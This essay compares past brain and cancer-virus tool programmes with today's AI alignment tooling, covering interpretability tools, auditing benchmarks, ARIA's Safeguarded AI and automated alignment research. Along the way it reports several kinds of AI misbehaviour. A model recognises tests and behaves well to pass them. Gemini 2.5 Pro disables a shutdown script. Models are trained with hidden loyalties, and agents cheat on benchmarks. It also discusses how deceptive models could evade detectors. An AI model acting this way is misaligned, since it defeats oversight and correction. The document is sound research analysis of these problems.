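Blue Brain's publications have more than 20,000 citations, an average of about 70 each, so other scientists have noticed its work. But citations are weak evidence of adoption, because a scientist can cite a simulation without ever running it. There is little public evidence so far that unconnected laboratories run these models regularly. By Scicurious's estimate, a new technique takes six and a half years to produce useful results in other laboratories, which would make it too early to call the software a failure.

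The virus programme's reagents found users more easily, because many laboratories already wanted to study viruses and could not get good material. Blue Brain's software is useful mainly to people who already think detailed simulation is a good way to study the brain, and many neuroscientists don't.

### Planned and accidental benefits

| Benefit | What the planners expected | What else it depended on |
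|---|---|---|
| Standard viruses, cells and reagents | Planned from the start | Years of quality control |
| First human retrovirus | They were looking for a human leukaemia virus | The accidental discovery of interleukin-2 |
| Isolation of HIV | Nobody knew of AIDS | The Pasteur group and Gallo's methods |
| Oncogenes | They expected viruses to be the cause | Decades of earlier work on chicken viruses |
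| Nearly 7,000 protein structures | Planned from the start | Older methods and an existing archive |
| AlphaFold | They planned the goal but not the method | The rest of the archive and advances in AI |

Nearly all the tools were planned, but their uses were accidental to varying degrees. NCI paid for reagents that could identify a retrovirus, and Gallo used them for exactly that, so NCI deserves much of the credit even though its contracts had ended by then. It deserves less credit for oncogenes, because discovering them required people to abandon the idea that had justified the spending.

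Some unplanned results came about because NCI's managers were flexible. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir, describes a team that surveyed cancer patients for one group of viruses, found nothing, and needed a new purpose to replace the one it had been funded for. Robert Huebner, one of the programme's leaders, kept supporting the team's work even when it seemed to fall outside his own interests, and the team moved on to retroviruses. Zinder's committee had criticised the programme for its vague targets, but a stricter programme might have ended this team's work.

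People can also fail to recognise a benefit they had planned for. In 1978 a new NCI director gathered leading scientists to review the field, and two Nobel laureates argued about a vaccine against hepatitis B, which seemed to be linked to liver cancer. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the virus, supported the vaccine. Baltimore replied, in Scheffler's paraphrase, that preventing every case of liver cancer in sub-Saharan Africa would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer at home. NCI had wanted to prevent cancer by vaccination all along, and the hepatitis B vaccine became one of the most effective ways to do so.

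### Why late benefits are weak support for a plan

In 1964, NCI had to decide whether a large campaign for a cancer vaccine was a good use of money. It justified the campaign on the grounds that human cancer viruses probably existed and that finding one would lead to a vaccine. The campaign later helped with HIV, but that doesn't confirm the reasoning, because the planners would have been just as right or wrong about cancer if AIDS had never appeared.

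We should expect some unplanned benefit from almost any programme of that size. NCI's contracts employed 2,290 people, including technical staff. When so many capable people work on related problems for years and exchange materials, some of what they produce will be useful to somebody. A defender of the plan has to show that it produced more than the money would have produced if spent in other ways.

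NCI could have funded more virology grants instead. It gave about 100 outside the programme for a total of $7 million, or $70,000 each, while the average contract was worth about $320,000. Nobody knows whether several hundred more grants would have led to oncogenes sooner, so the later discoveries show that the contracts were not wasted, but not that they were a better choice than grants.

The longer a result takes, the more people contribute to it and the easier it is to forget some of them. Interleukin-2 grew out of the search for human retroviruses and helped to transform cancer medicine, as the University of South Florida, where Gallo now works, described in 2026. That history is not grounds for counting cancer immunotherapy among the virus programme's achievements, because Gallo had said that interleukin-2 did not come from the programme.

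Late benefits also have no deadline, so if a disappointing programme can always be vindicated in another twenty years, no result can count against it. Zinder's committee had to judge the programme on what it knew at the time. It could not have waited until 1983 to see whether the reagents would help with a disease that doctors had not yet described. Its advice to keep the supplies and reform the contracts still looks sensible.

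The programmes people remember are also a selective sample. Scheffler set out to explain how molecular biology had become big science, rather than to trace what became of a particular programme, and told the Cancer History Project that cancer viruses turned up wherever he looked. Working backwards from a success is a good way to explain it, but it finds the programmes that contributed and misses those whose tools were left in a freezer and later thrown out. The Protein Structure Initiative is easier to remember kindly now that AlphaFold exists, and Blue Brain would probably get much less attention without Markram's famous promise.

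To find out how often tool-building pays off, someone would have to list the large programmes that began in a given period, before looking at their results, and then follow all of them. The Protein Structure Initiative kept a similar record of its own work. Its centres registered the proteins they intended to study, more than 350,000 in all, and the initiative's *TargetTrack 2000-2017* preserves the list. The centres finished nearly 7,000 structures, about one for every 50 targets. This ratio includes the unsuccessful attempts, but it is not a fair measure of the centres' skill because registering a protein took almost no effort.

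## Which alignment projects already promise tools?

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is at least as open-ended as understanding the brain, and many of the people working on it have also chosen to build tools. The US government pays for a service that lets researchers look inside large AI models. The UK government and the AI developers Google DeepMind and Anthropic give away software for studying and testing models. When researchers have tried some of these tools on practical tasks, simpler methods have often done as well or better.

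### Why a perfect score was not an endpoint

In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

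It is hard to say what score would show that the work was finished if a score of 0 percent did not. Developers also want to align future models, which may differ in important ways from any they can test now.

Interpretability, the study of how the inside of an AI model produces its outputs, has no agreed endpoint either. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number inside it, much as Jonas and Kording could record every transistor on their chip. But nobody can check an explanation against the concepts the model really uses, because nobody has a list of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the DeepMind team behind the pragmatic vision, wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether such "true concepts" exist.

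### Six tools

| Tool | Who builds or funds it | What it provides | Evidence of use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | Northeastern University, with US government money | Remote access to the insides of large open models | 951 programmers have bookmarked its main software | Open to researchers, free of charge |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Tools that split the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 models into simpler features | Outside researchers have published studies with it | Available, though basic research on such tools is no longer a priority for the team |
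| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin, who started it in 2023 | A website for exploring those features | DeepMind puts its demonstrations there | Online |
| Circuit tracing | Anthropic | Software that maps how features lead to an output | Neuronpedia hosts an interface for it | Open source since 2025 |
| Petri | Anthropic | An AI auditor that looks for bad behaviour | Mostly studies from Anthropic's own research fellowship | Open source since 2025 |
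| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | A framework for writing and running tests of AI models | Anthropic built Petri on it | Open source since 2024 |

Of the six projects, NDIF is the closest to research infrastructure. Few universities can afford the computers that run the largest models. A researcher uses NDIF's software library, NNsight, to write a short program that specifies which internal values to read or change. NDIF then runs the program on a model that many people share (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025, *NNsight and NDIF*). Northeastern University (2024) said that no infrastructure with this capability existed at the time.

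The National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $9 million for the project and had committed $6.2 million of it by October 2025, according to HigherGov, which tracks US government awards. NSF wanted to learn how large models work and how they affect society, so alignment is only one possible use. The university planned workshops for students and a partnership with a network of 63 universities and colleges (Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*). NDIF now advertises free access on its website. Like EBRAINS's registrations, the bookmarks from Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* show interest, but not how many people use the service in a typical month.

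NDIF's developers have also approached neuroscientists. In *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, they point out that nobody can yet record and alter the activity of a whole brain in fine detail, and offer artificial networks as a substitute in which researchers can do both.

Gemma Scope consists mainly of sparse autoencoders. A language model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each of its layers it represents a token as a long list of numbers, *h*. A sparse autoencoder turns *h* into a much longer list, *f*(*h*), in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, give the standard equations:

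*f*(*h*) = σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f*(*h*) + *b*₂

The autoencoder learns the weights *W* and *b* in training, which pushes the rebuilt list *ĥ* towards *h* and penalises the number of nonzero entries in *f*(*h*). The function σ sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Each entry of *f*(*h*) is a feature, and many each respond to a single recognisable concept. The bridging assumption is that researchers who can see which features are active will be better able to understand, monitor or correct the model.

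DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* reports that making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. That is roughly nine times as much as the BRAIN Initiative's archives hold. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still offered both versions in August 2026.

On Neuronpedia, anyone can type in a sentence and see which features become active. Smith and colleagues admitted that features often don't match any clear explanation. Anthropic's circuit tracing estimates how features influence each other in producing a particular output. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced that the site was adding circuit tracing for DeepMind's new release, so Anthropic's and DeepMind's tools now work together to some extent.

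Petri and Inspect are tools for testing how AI models behave. A researcher using Inspect supplies a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and the software runs the model and records what it does. Petri starts from short instructions, has one AI model hold long conversations with another, and then scores the transcripts for worrying behaviour. Inspect has been adopted by people who did not make it, since a government developed it and Anthropic built Petri on it. The evidence that outsiders have adopted Petri is weaker, because the two 2026 studies discussed below that used it came largely from Anthropic's own fellows.

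### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods could not. They chose the task of detecting when a user asks a model for something harmful. They counted a prompt as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

The simpler method, a linear probe, multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights by training on labelled examples. The probe can use every number in *h*, including ones that predict harm only by coincidence in those examples. The team expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to pick up fewer coincidences and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

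The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. The harmful prompts came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from different sources, including some that merely looked harmful. They also disguised harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals, and kept two jailbreaks out of the training set. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capital letters.

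The team read the activity at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

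The team also trained a linear probe on *ĥ*, the autoencoder's reconstruction. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information that was most useful to the probe on unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe was so close to perfect that the autoencoders could at best have tied. The team had said in advance that coming close by a different method would still be a good sign, but the autoencoders did not come close. However, this was one task on one fairly small model, and harmful intent may be too vague a concept for a handful of features to capture, however good the autoencoder is.

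The comparison was also slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because examining their features helped the team clean the data. One feature responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this clue and others like it. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse.

Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were still worth keeping for debugging but that the field had probably invested too much in them. They made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

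### What other researchers found

Other groups had been running similar tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting faults in a dataset, the one task DeepMind's autoencoders had done well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they tried hard to find a better simple method. Researchers at Anthropic found that autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. According to Smith and colleagues, this advantage came from combining evidence across a whole prompt, which other kinds of probe can also do.

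Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggest one reason for the poor results. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the autoencoders should find, but the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Artificial data may be a poor guide to real models, but the result makes it harder to assume that a model uses a feature just because it has a neat label.

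A defender of autoencoders could reply that this misses their purpose. Researchers who know they are looking for harmful intent can collect examples and train a probe, but an autoencoder should be more useful when nobody knows what is wrong with a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid confessing to it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

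The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. Autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. With the best tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings, the model continued them as plain text outside its usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. This tool raised the success rate to 58 percent without looking inside the model.

Petri did slightly worse overall than ordinary conversation, at 30.9 percent, but it helped the investigator find different things. The investigator identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri, compared with 17 with conversation alone. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern opportunities for sabotage, so instructions written for other kinds of behaviour might work better.

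Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it is a reason not to attribute every failure to the tools. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a more capable one might have used the evidence better.

But stronger models also failed to benefit in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 read a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers the program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts, so the names had probably misled it.

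The team collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Opus sometimes had only the conversation and sometimes also had one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. Models from OpenAI and Google did no better with them, and another AI's overnight search for better ways to use them did not help.

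The tools usually reported both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One of the three, which describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences, reported the causal link in only 0.6 percent of the cases where there was one. For the program above, that would be like reporting that the model detected the word "max" and computed a range, without reporting that one led to the other.

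Anyone could answer these questions by changing the prompt and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues chose them because the answers can be checked. Developers most want such tools for questions whose answers cannot be checked, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test without saying so. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for these harder ones. However, Anthropic exposed the problem with Sonnet 4.5 by altering the model's activity, which Karvonen's team did not allow tools to do.

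Results from later in 2026 are a little more favourable. In October, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reported an audit of models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped the auditor find biases about race, but one made the auditor markedly worse at finding biases about age.

In November, Mallagundla and Patel of the company Mercity used Gemma Scope 2 to build a monitor that labels the topic of each token as a model writes. A company could use such a monitor to notice when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. They trained small programs on 7,000 artificial conversations about seven business topics, using 150 autoencoder features from each of ten layers. Programs that used the model's raw activity had to be several times larger to perform as well.

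This advantage is real but modest. It appeared on a practical task and for a concept that researchers knew in advance, where earlier results would have led them to expect none. However, the autoencoders made the monitor smaller but no more accurate, and anyone who used it would still have to run the autoencoders at ten layers. Noticing that a conversation has moved from invoices to tax is also much easier than noticing that a model is deceiving its user.

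### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

According to an earlier Google DeepMind progress report, the team's two main goals were once to scale up sparse autoencoders and to do more basic science on them. In late 2025 the team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering AI models. It would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, and measure its progress on what it called proxy tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

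A project under this approach begins with a "North Star", a real problem such as finding evidence that a model is secretly working against its developers. The team then looks for a proxy task that it can measure on today's models, where success would convince it that it had made progress on the real problem. For example, it might give a model a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising.

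Like a deliverable, a proxy task is something a team can finish and an outsider can check, but it doesn't commit the team to any particular tool. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, and the team solved the problem without looking inside the model. They read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions were causing the behavior. Once they specified that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

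The team cited the rapid progress of AI and the mixed record of interpretability research as reasons for the change, but thought the strongest argument was that the new approach seemed likely to have more impact. One of its examples was its own 2024 work, which judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful, or for what. The team felt it had learned far more from tests like the one on harmful prompts.

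In comments on the announcement, one critic argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs by asking what would be useful within ten years. The DeepMind team partly agreed. It thought some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argued that too many already did. The team considers Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, unusually successful. That group mostly follows its curiosity and uses measurable tasks to check its findings at the end.

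Other critics worried about the measurements. A sympathetic reply, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, warned that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the further it tends to drift from the real goal. The team itself had given the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector could pass a test but miss any competent liar. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile, arguing that measurable success will crowd out understanding altogether.

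That could happen, but the older research also involved optimizing metrics. The team spent much of 2024 improving one that was further from anything useful than the new metrics are. The critics' strongest argument is for a mixture of approaches, which the team also says it wants.

The team still released Gemma Scope 2 at about the same time as this change, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had made basic research on such tools a lower priority. The two decisions are compatible because the team still thinks autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for. But outsiders who adopt Gemma Scope 2 should know that DeepMind's largest release of interpretability tools came from a team that no longer expected such tools to transform the field.

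### ARIA moves £18 million into tools

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) went in the other direction, from building an AI system to building tools. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea of a "gatekeeper", an AI that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. A 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, divided the work into three parts: a mathematical language and software platform, machine learning, and applications. ARIA planned to award a single £18 million grant for the machine learning.

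ARIA never made that award. In its interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, programme director David Dalrymple said that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities ARIA had meant to fund would probably soon arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be chosen. When he mentioned this to a colleague, the colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" They stopped it shortly before applications closed.

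ARIA confirmed the sum six months later. Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that it had moved the £18 million from machine learning to tools. The reports of a shift are therefore correct, although ARIA had set this money aside and not yet spent it. It had already paid for a short first stage, in which up to five teams could develop full proposals.

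The tools are for proving that a system is safe. An engineer writes a mathematical description of the system, such as a power grid and its control software, and a specification it must meet, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. AI agents search for a proof that the system meets the specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

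People still have to trust the description and the specification. A proof that the grid is stable is worth little if the engineer forgot about storms. Ammann recognises this, and part of the programme pays for software that helps people write specifications and look for hidden assumptions in them.

ARIA introduced its interview with Dalrymple by saying that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Ammann was more candid and called the revised plan a "new programme vision". The original vision was to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

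According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity applications. One reason was that developers had made powerful and potentially dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA had hoped might not happen.

These are sensible responses to events, but they take the programme further from alignment. Software with a proof of its security is harder for criminals or a misaligned AI to break into, though the proof doesn't change what the AI is trying to do. Ammann also notes that the programme's success depends partly on how aligned and reliable other people's AI models turn out to be, a dependence the original plan was meant to reduce.

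But the new aim is easier to check. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a proof of its security, and outsiders can test a firewall by trying to break through it. In November 2026 ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software on a rolling basis. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build.

ARIA had committed all the money for tools by May 2026. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of the theoretical projects had closed by September, including one on the mathematics of AI safety, but many others were still running. The theorists are supposed to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. The software will be open source, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will use it to train their models, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test. If they do,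 the tools will make AI more capable as well as easier to check.

The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to Ammann, one question it has not yet answered is who will maintain, document and govern the tools after that.

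## What do the brain projects imply for alignment tooling?

People who fund alignment tools can reuse most of what the brain programmes learned about managing tools, but they can't be as patient. A neuroscientist can hope that people will find the best use for a good probe in fifteen years. Alignment researchers probably have less time, and they study models that developers soon replace. Some alignment tools could also make AI more capable. On the other hand, AI agents can now do some of the work that made tools slow and expensive to build.

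### One more step than in neuroscience

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, and examines whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Many earlier studies assumed that it does, an assumption the survey calls "largely untested".

The brain programmes aimed to understand the brain, so a tool that led to that understanding would have succeeded. Alignment also requires using the understanding to make a model safer. Interpretability researchers could explain a model far better than anyone has explained a brain and still not know how to correct it.

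This makes it even more important to name the question a tool should help answer. David Hansel complained that the Human Brain Project had never done so. For an alignment tool, a useful question might be whether developers can use it to catch a model lying about having finished a task, when they would miss the lie by reading the model's output. The tool then has to do better than reading the output. Barez and colleagues apply the same standard when they ask whether people could do a safety task just as well without interpretability.

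A list of questions will leave out dangers nobody has thought of. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. This is a good argument for exploratory tools, but funders can also test whether those tools find hidden behaviours like the ones planted for *AuditBench*. A tool that misses planted problems is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

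Funders should also review a tool's answers separately from its output and adoption. The Human Brain Project's reviewers had many figures on the platform but none on understanding, and an alignment funder could easily end up with download counts and no measure of understanding. People who can judge the answers are hard to find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement on which of two was better was 53 percent, hardly more than chance. It rose to 68 percent after they talked in pairs, counting only the judgements in which they felt strong confidence.

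A panel that only reads proposals for alignment tools will therefore often be guessing. It would do better if its members discussed the proposals before scoring them, and better still if they agreed on a test in advance and judged each tool by the result.

### Which outsiders to involve

Alignment tools need outside users early, as the Human Brain Project's platforms did, but the most important outside user will often be an AI company. The company decides whether to release its models, and usually only its own staff can look inside the most capable ones. A university researcher who uses a tool on a small open model shows that the software works, but not that it will influence decisions about powerful models.

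Before paying for a tool, a funder could ask an AI developer what result from it would make the developer delay a release or retrain a model. If the developer can't name one, the tool may be widely used without affecting these decisions. Developers may also prefer tools that are unlikely to produce unwelcome results, so independent evaluators should help write the specification.

Adoption should be much faster than in neuroscience because software users can skip most of the grant applications and laboratory work behind Scicurious's estimate of six and a half years. Some of the new users are AI agents, which start using a tool as soon as somebody adds it to their instructions. This makes usage counts even less informative than they were for EBRAINS. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 training methods, so benchmark logs would record heavy use that all came from one team.

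### Tools for models that developers replace

Mouse brains will change little by 2035, so a good atlas made today will still be accurate then. Language models change much faster. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals for *TASTE*, but were testing Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 by the time they published their results in August 2026. An autoencoder learns its features from one model's activity, so Google DeepMind had to train a new set when it moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

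A change in a model's design can cause more trouble for tools than a new version does. Barez and colleagues give the example of models that contain many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. If a researcher alters the activity at one layer, the model may send the text to different experts in later layers. The researcher then can't easily tell whether the alteration changed the answer directly or by changing which experts were used.

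However, methods last longer than products. Researchers have adapted several techniques used on transformers, the dominant design for language models, to quite different designs such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success according to Barez and colleagues. Findings about a model go out of date sooner than findings about a mouse brain, but they are easier to check because two laboratories can study identical copies of a model, whereas no two mice have the same brain.

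The lesson about upkeep still holds, but the money should go to different things. EBRAINS struggled to find steady funding for a catalogue and an atlas that will be useful for decades. An alignment funder should pay to maintain software that works with many models, and to repeat important tests whenever a new model appears. It can let most model-specific products lapse, because the models they describe may no longer be in use.

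### Tools that could speed up capabilities

Unlike better electrodes, which don't make mice smarter, tools that help people understand how a model works may also help them build a stronger one. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, describes how this could happen in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

A model trained on text in which somebody does simple maths while talking like a pirate gets better at maths and also picks up the pirate talk. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to split the change that training would make into labelled features, some about maths and some about pirates. The aim is to let a developer keep the maths and reject the pirate talk. Simply deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns the pirate talk another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms do work.

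A developer could use the same approach to stop a model from learning to deceive. Goodfire also expects it to let models learn from fewer examples, which would have the commercial benefit of making capable AI cheaper to train.

Researchers have argued about this trade-off for years. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* thought interpretability had hardly affected capabilities because it was "not good yet". The commenter expected large effects on capabilities if someone could understand a game-playing AI well enough to rewrite its method by hand, and thought alignment needed tools of that quality. On this view, tools good enough for alignment would probably also affect capabilities.

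*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* argues, more optimistically, that such tools, used correctly, help alignment much more than capabilities, although some kinds of research remain risky. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* argues that there are reasons to keep even interpretability research closed.

These positions are easier to reconcile for particular tools than for interpretability as a whole. A test that detects lying is much less useful for building models than a method for choosing what a model learns. Funders can usually publish the test, but should think harder before releasing the method. They can't treat openness as almost purely good, as the brain programmes could, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from adopting or checking a tool.

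Using a tool in training can also make it less reliable as a test, since a model may learn to pass the tool's check while keeping the fault. Goodfire acknowledges this problem and suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. In its experiments on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it ran its detector on a frozen copy of the model during training, and the detector still worked on the trained model afterwards. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about deception, because a deceptive model may have more to gain from evading detection.

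### Less time for lucky accidents

The cancer virus programme's supplies helped researchers find a human leukaemia virus sixteen years after the programme began, and alignment researchers may not have that long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project say that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

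If they are right, a tool that starts to help in 2032 may come too late to influence how developers build such systems. In that case, the tool's supporters couldn't justify it by hoping for unplanned benefits.

Forecasts like this one change a lot. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed, but less than three months later they moved them much earlier. The November update relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI has sped up one company's work, and it warns that its modelling may contain errors. Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI can't yet automate AI R&D, though this doesn't rule out that it will next year.

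This uncertainty is a reason not to plan only for 2027, but it isn't very reassuring. The same group's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) had also moved its forecast dates closer, by more than a year for the automation of coding.

A better reply is that AI fast enough to shorten the deadline would also shorten the wait for unplanned benefits, since agents might try a neglected tool on hundreds of problems in a week. But people would then depend on AI agents to find out whether AI is safe, just when they were least sure that those agents were aligned. It seems wiser to favour tools that could help answer a question within a year or so, and to keep a smaller share of the funding for slower work in case the forecasts are wrong.

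### What agents make cheap

Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could read one another's results. For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

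closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. The researchers took the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers had proposed ideas for. This took them 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour in pay for the researchers.

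The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Even so, the result weakens one of the usual reasons for large tool programmes, which is that tools can need years of expensive refinement, as GCaMP6 did. If agents can write and refine research software this cheaply, a funder shouldn't promise five years of salaries to do it by hand.

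Good measurements are harder to get. When the agents worked to improve on a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, so they needed several benchmarks, which people had chosen and checked. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving agents the tasks whose scores anyone can verify. People would still decide which scores matter, and they would work on questions that are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

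Agents are also less reliable at choosing what to study. On the 92 pairs of proposals in *TASTE*, the best model agreed with the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar gap in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-generated research proposals with papers that people later published. The proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected chance of success.

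A funder shouldn't count on this gap lasting. *TASTE* used only 92 pairs of proposals, so the models' scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The best model reached 69 percent when the two proposals addressed different questions. A commenter estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and thought the model, too, had been given too little to work with. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments already exceeds an expert baseline.

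Better judgement would not remove the need to check the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving everyone confident in a misaligned model. Cheap tools make this more likely in one respect, because they produce more results than anyone has time to examine.

### A hypothetical deception detector

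A hypothetical team is building a platform that reads a model's internal activity and warns when the model is deceiving its user. With numbers invented for illustration, the team has a 0.8 chance of meeting the platform's specification. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that outside evaluators and developers adopt the platform. If they adopt it, there is a 0.1 chance that it resolves the safety question of whether they can catch deception they would otherwise miss.

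0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04

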